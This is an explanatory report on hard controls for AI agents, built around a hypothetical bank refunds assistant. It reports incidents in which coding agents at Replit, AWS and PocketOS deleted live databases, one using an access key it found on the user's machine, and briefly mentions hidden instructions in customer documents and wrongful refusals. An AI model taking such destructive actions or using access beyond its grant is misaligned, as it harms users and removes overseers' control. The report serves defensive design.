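Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible". Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan and discuss but not change anything. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying that the separation would "prevent this categorically", a claim that a more strongly worded instruction to the agent could not have justified.

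According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database, though for most apps it has read-only access to a copy. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, such as by deleting a column, and that change reaches the production database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and applies them only after the user approves. A careless user could still approve a destructive change, but the agent can't make one alone. The documentation also notes that some apps use an outside database, so their owners should check separately what the agent can do there.

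Instructions to people have the same weakness. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of large firms in late 2025. APRA (2026) found that many relied on policies or after-the-fact checks to control staff use of unapproved AI tools, and lacked technical restrictions that would have blocked it.

### Was Kiro or an access setting to blame at Amazon?

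In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tools had contributed to at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. According to GeekWire's summary, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that, according to the report, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval.

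In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

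Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage disagree more about blame than about what happened. In its rebuttal, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted anything, and the press account relies on unnamed sources. But in both accounts, someone had too much access. Amazon's main remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, limits what one engineer can do with or without an agent. If Amazon is right that the agent's involvement was a coincidence, the outage is a good argument for controls that don't depend on the component. Still, excess permissions only do harm when used, and an agent might use one that an engineer would not.

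Kiro's default of asking first is a weaker protection than a narrow role, because users can change which actions it may take without asking.

Limits on an agent's account also don't cover people who act on its advice. In March 2026 Amazon's retail website suffered several serious outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon attributed one of them to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Internal documents seen by the press originally described a larger role for AI, which Amazon disputes. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon has also said publicly that its systems let a user error have "broader impact than it should have". The bank has the same exposure whenever a clerk accepts the assistant's suggestion on a $900 dispute, because the clerk's limit applies instead of the assistant's $50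 limit.

### Backups that an agent could delete

In April 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to an account from the database's host, Railway (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), the agent found an access key stored on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a delete command. The key gave access to everything in the customer's account, though Railway also offered keys limited to a single project. A deletion made on Railway's website would have waited 48 hours, but commands sent by a program took effect immediately.

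Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command deleted both. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway, which also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, eventually recovered all the data. It now delays deletions by 48 hours, regardless of how the command is sent.

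Like a limit, a delay works whatever prompted the command, because it gives people time to act. The bank could hold each of the assistant's refunds for two hours. Customers would hardly notice, and staff could cancel a bad batch without asking anyone for the money back.

### Fixed rules around a variable model

These cases suggest a general design, in which the model can propose anything but only fixed rules can change the official record. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, call it a "Deterministic Envelope". The process starts from an accepted record. The model then works in a bounded space, where it can search, draft and use tools, and may do so differently on each run. At the exit, a check decides whether the result becomes part of the record:

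```
accepted record → model's result y → does π(y) satisfy C? → new record

↓ no
                                      old record stands
```

Here π(y) picks out the properties of the result that matter to the process, and C is the list of conditions they must meet. The firm fixes both before the run, and the model can't change either.

In Mandl and colleagues' example, a coding agent has to make a payment program reject invalid account numbers. In one run, the agent's code passes every check. In another, the code uses a software library the firm hasn't approved, so a check rejects it. In a third, the code differs from the first run's but does the same job, and it also passes. The two accepted versions count as equivalent because they differ only in ways that don't matter to the process.

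For the disputes assistant, π(y) would include the amount, the original payment, the card receiving the money, and any earlier refunds. It would leave out the wording of the letter. The payment system would release a refund only if it met all of these conditions:

- The original payment exists and is no more than 120 days old.
- The money goes back to the card that paid.
- Refunds on that payment without staff approval total no more than $50.
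- The assistant's refunds over the past 24 hours total no more than $5,000.

The third condition stops the assistant from paying a $90 claim as two refunds of $45. The bank would need a similar limit per customer to stop it from splitting one complaint into several disputes.

The assistant's letter to the customer also has to wait until the check is done, because rejecting the payment doesn't undo a promise of a refund. Mandl and colleagues likewise say that a firm has to control any irreversible outside effect before it happens.

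They recommend giving a model the most freedom where results are easy to check and reverse. They recommend human approval or no model where results are hard to check and impossible to reverse. A refund falls in between, because a program can easily check the amount but not whether the customer deserves the money.

The design limits the effects of nondeterminism but does not make decisions consistent. The assistant could refund a hotel booking on one run and refer it to staff on the next, and both results would satisfy the rules. The rules also cover only what someone thought to include. In the account-number example, nobody specified whether lowercase letters were acceptable, so two approved programs could treat them differently. If the bank used a second model to make the final check, that check would vary too. Mandl and colleagues argue for the design but have not tested it.

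### How much can the assistant lose in a day?

| Controls in force | Most the assistant can wrongly refund in a day |
|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | No fixed limit |
| An enforced limit of $50 a dispute | $27,500, if all 550 disputes get the maximum |
| The same limit and a daily cap of $5,000 | $5,000 |

These limits hold whatever the model does, provided that every refund passes through the same check. The daily cap also limits losses from an agent that invents disputes, which the $50 limit alone would not. The cap should apply to any 24-hour period, because one that resets at midnight would allow $10,000 in refunds within a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after.

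Over a year, the cap still allows about $1.8 million in refunds, so it mainly gives the bank time to notice a fault. An additional hourly limit of $500 would spread the first $5,000 over at least nine hours. These figures cover only the refunds, not staff time, compensation or fines.

Many small errors can stay below every limit. Suppose the assistant normally pays 60 refunds a day averaging $25, or $1,500 in total. If a fault doubled that total, the extra refunds would cost almost $550,000 a year without ever triggering the cap. A daily cap of $2,000 would catch the fault but would also interrupt valid refunds on busy days. The monthly sample of disputes would reveal the fault, since about 11% of decisions would be wrong, but the bank could lose about $45,000 while waiting for the sample.

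The limits also can't stop a wrong decision within the assistant's authority. For example, a $40 refund to someone who doesn't deserve it meets every condition above.

Refusals are a bigger gap, because an assistant could refuse every customer without breaking a spending limit. If it wrongly refused ten customers a day who were each owed $40, they would lose $146,000 a year in total, and none of that would count towards the limit. The bank can allow the assistant to pay a claim or refer it, but allow only a person to reject it. Some staff will simply follow the assistant's suggestion, so the bank would still need its blind sample.

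### Can the bank manage without the assistant?

Staff should suspend the assistant by disabling its payment account, not by telling it to stop. The bank can test this on a quiet morning by disabling the account, sending a trial refund, and timing how long the payment system takes to reject it. The test should include refunds already in a queue, because these might still go out after the suspension. Someone on every shift needs the authority to disable the account without calling a manager.

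Shelby argues that a fallback that a firm has documented but not resourced isn't a control. If the firm has dismantled the manual process or let it decay, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional". A real fallback needs enough staff who practise the work and can still do it without AI. In one of Shelby's hypothetical cases, a firm can easily replace its customer-service assistant because it has kept a contact centre that can handle all the calls. The danger is that the firm will later shrink the contact centre to save money, without anyone recording that the fallback has gone.

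The disputes department could lose its fallback in the same way. Suppose the bank employs three people to handle disputes, and with the assistant's sorting and suggestions they spend an average of two minutes on each one. The table shows what would happen if the bank suspended the assistant and each person worked seven and a half hours a day.

| Time per dispute without the assistant | Staff needed | Disputes three people can handle in a day | Backlog after two weeks |
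|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, in practice | About 6 | 270 | About 3,900 |
| 8 minutes, out of practice | About 10 | 169 | About 5,300 |

A reduced service would need fewer people. An ordinary program could handle double charges. If those made up 30% of disputes, four or five experienced staff could handle the rest. They would have to check customers' messages for frauds in progress first, because an ordinary program can't reliably find those.

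The eight minutes is an assumption, and Shelby gives no measurements of how fast such skills fade. The bank could measure this by working without the assistant for one day every three months, timing the work and checking the decisions. Staff already decide some disputes without seeing the assistant's answer, and taking turns on these would help everyone stay in practice between those days.

APRA found that few of the firms it examined had demonstrated robust contingency plans or tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI provider. It now expects firms to have credible fallbacks wherever AI supports critical operations. When PocketOS's database disappeared, its customers had to improvise. Jacobs reports that the company's founder spent hours helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

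### Is a second vendor's model a real substitute?

Shelby recommends putting a layer of software between a firm's applications and its vendor, so the firm can connect a different model without rewriting everything. This solves the technical part of the switch, but a prompt written for one model may work badly with another, so the second model needs its own recent acceptance test.

How much a second model helps depends on why the bank suspended the first.

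| Reason for the suspension | Would a second vendor's model help? | Would staff help? |
|---|---|---|
| The first vendor's service is down | Yes, unless both vendors use the same failed cloud service | Yes |
| An update made the first model worse | Yes, if the second has passed a recent test | Yes |
| A new kind of dispute misleads the first model | Perhaps not, as different models often make the same mistakes | Probably, once they know about it |
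| Customers hide instructions in documents | Perhaps not, as the same trick may work on both | Yes, as staff wouldn't obey them |
| The bank's refund policy file is wrong | No, as the second model would read the same file | Only if they notice the mistake |

Even two suppliers may not be independent. APRA warns that firms often can't see which underlying model a product uses, so a bank could buy its main service and its substitute from two companies that use the same model. Shelby notes that many firms depend on the same few vendors. If one vendor failed, its customers might all turn to the others, and the bank's second vendor could run short of capacity just when the bank needed it.

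The bank can keep the second model ready at little cost by running it in shadow on the 20 disputes that staff decide independently each day. After a month it would have 600 comparisons under current conditions, enough to notice a serious problem before having to rely on the model. But if the disputes themselves are the problem, the bank still needs people who can decide a case from the customer's message and the payment record.
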